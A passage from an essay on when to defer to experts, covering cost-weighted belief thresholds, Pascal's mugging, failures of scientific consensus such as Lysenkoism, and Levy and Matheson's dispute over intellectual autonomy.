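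| Claim | Cost of acting if false | Cost of ignoring if true | Threshold | Average cost of acting at 30% | Average cost of ignoring at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heart drug doesn't work | 10 | 2 | 83% | 7 | 0.6 |
| The additive damages the kidneys | 2 | 10 | 17% | 1.4 | 3 |

It makes sense to keep taking the drug and change your biscuits, even though you find the two claims equally likely. You don't have to believe the additive is harmful to avoid it, and you would mislead your friends if you told them it was.

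You can also use these figures to decide when to stop checking. Switching biscuits carries an average loss of 1.4, because the switch may be unnecessary. A test that settled the question would save you that loss, so it is worth doing only if the time and money it takes add up to less than 1.4.

Experts have thresholds too. Levy points out that researchers must weigh false alarms against missed dangers, and that their values affect how they do it. A toxicologist who calls an additive harmful only when she is 95% sure may say that nobody has shown it to be harmful while privately thinking there is a 40% chance that it is, which is well above your threshold for changing biscuits. So it is better to ask her how likely the harm is than whether she would call the additive harmful. Levy has suggested giving more weight to experts who share your values, though he says it is hard to tell which values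 influenced a finding.

A writer can exploit the calculation by exaggerating the stakes. If ignoring a true claim would do a million units of harm and acting on a false one would do 2, the threshold is about one in 500,000, and almost any claim will pass it. Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward, so even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify handing it over. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against it, or met anyone who lives by it. At the least, the size of the stakes is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. If you can't check an author's claims about kidney chemistry, you may find the predicted number of deaths just as hard to check.

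### When consensus is a poor default

A consensus is only as reliable as the process that produced it. Researchers in psychology and several other sciences have failed to reproduce many published results, a problem known as the replication crisis. Levy accepts that experts in these fields often knew less than they thought, and expects some findings that now seem reliable to fail too. He also mentions a worry that specialists who know only their own narrow areas may appear to agree while misunderstanding one another.

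Experts in a young field may agree because the people who disagreed left. Suppose 1,000 people hear a new theory that depends on a five-step argument, and each step convinces 60% of those who accepted the previous steps. About 78 people will accept the whole argument. If only they go on to study the theory, the field will begin with complete agreement, whether or not the theory is true. The people who rejected it will return to their own subjects, and few of them will publish their reasons. An outsider can ask whether anyone who doubted the theory at first has since tested it and been persuaded.

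Other fields are old but have no good outside test. Psychologists call a field low-validity if its experts don't get quick and reliable feedback on their judgements. Levy cites two well-known findings:

- the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' economic and political predictions were no more reliable than other people's;
- Robyn Dawes found that patients of psychiatrists and psychologists did no better than patients of counsellors with minimal training.

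Levy thinks that laypeople can learn which fields are like this, and that a field is harder to fake than a credential. In political forecasting, some amateurs beat the experts, though not by enough to be reliable. Levy attributes much of their success to methods anyone can learn, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. If a pundit says a government will fall this year, the share of similar governments that fell within a year is a better starting point than the pundit's confidence.

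Political pressure can also produce a false consensus. Soviet scientific institutions were among the most advanced in the world, yet they promoted Lysenkoism, a false theory of heredity that badly damaged Soviet farming. Levy thinks people should defer to scientific institutions only when the rest of civil society also accepts their authority. He admits that this safeguard fails if both go wrong together, and that nothing fully independent of these institutions can guarantee their reliability.

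Sometimes there is no consensus because no specialist has looked at the question. Matheson lists other cases in which you can't defer, such as when you have no time to consult anyone. In some fields, which Nguyen calls cognitive islands, only an expert can recognise another expert. Matheson says you have to think for yourself in these cases. That seems right about deciding what to do, but you can often decide using a rough probability and leave the question open.

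Levy argues that laypeople who work things out for themselves rarely do better than even unreliable authorities. He may be right, but that comparison leaves out suspending judgement. If the authorities and your own reasoning are both unreliable, you will hold fewer false beliefs by following neither.

### The dispute over intellectual autonomy

Philosophers have long praised people who think for themselves. Descartes wanted to rely only on what he could clearly see or prove, and Kant described dependence on other people's guidance as immaturity. Modern defenders of thinking for oneself call the virtue intellectual autonomy, and few of them think it requires doing everything alone. Matheson quotes the philosopher Nathan King, who says it means "thinking for ourselves, not by ourselves". An autonomous person may get evidence and training from others but wants to see the reasons for a conclusion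 and weigh them herself.

Matheson sees a puzzle in this, because somebody else is nearly always better placed to answer your question. In one of his examples, Stan hears on the radio that Wayne Gretzky had so many assists that he would still be the leading points scorer in National Hockey League history if he had never scored a goal. Stan could add up the records of every game himself, but he would waste his time and probably make a mistake.

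Levy thinks the risk of mistakes is far more general. People who reject expert opinion often do a great deal of research. He cites a study of online groups opposed to covid-19 restrictions, whose members analysed raw county figures on masks and infections and held tutorials on handling data. The study shows that laypeople can work carefully and still be wrong, but not how often this happens, because people who did the same research and ended up agreeing with the experts would not have joined these groups. The experiments in which online searches made people more likely to believe false news are better evidence for Levy's view, because the researchers chose who searched.

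He does approve of what he calls shallow research, which means consulting reliable sources written for non-experts to find out whom to trust. Someone who comes across David Irving's denial of the Holocaust, for example, might read a book for general readers by the historian Richard Evans, but wouldn't need to search the German archives.

As Levy summarises them, Matheson's reasons for thinking for yourself are mostly about understanding. You may learn why a claim is true, or at least what the experts disagree about. You may also become humbler and better able to answer objections. Levy agrees that thinking for yourself can improve your understanding, and notes that this can happen even while your beliefs get worse. According to research by Dan Kahan, American conservatives who think climate change isn't a serious problem tend to know more about how it works than people who think it is.

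Levy doubts that doing your own research helps you much in answering objections. Suppose someone tells you that natural sources emit far more carbon dioxide than people do, so people can't be warming the planet. The figure is correct but misleading, because nature absorbs about as much as it emits, while human emissions add to the total. Unless your reading covered this point, you are no better off than someone who has read nothing. That person can reply that climate scientists must have thought of the objection.

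Another defence of autonomy is that groups need independent thinkers. If 11 people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the majority will be right 60% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, an independent majority will be right about 25% of the time. So this defence works for specialists, and for laypeople on questions they can judge better than chance. Levy replies that groups benefit from dissent mainly when institutions such as peer review channel it.

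He would like to replace the term "intellectual autonomy" with "intellectual interdependence", meaning the ability to think well with other people. He imagines philosophers who praise a virtue called "shouting down" and explain that it usually consists of listening respectfully. He thinks "autonomy" is almost as misleading, because the virtue it names mostly involves learning from others. He also thinks the term encourages people who tell one another to do their own research.

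Part of the dispute is about this word. In *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, Matheson criticises the "Maverick", who refuses to take anyone's word for anything, and he later wrote *Why it's OK not to think for yourself* (2023). Both he and Levy recommend deferring to experts about what is true and doing your own research to understand it. Levy still objects that Matheson overlooks how hard it is to keep believing the experts once your own research seems to contradict them.

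Levy is right to worry about this in fields where you find every side convincing, as Alexander did with ancient history. The danger is smaller when the step you're judging depends on something you already know about, as Meadow's multiplication did for the jurors at Sally Clark's trial.
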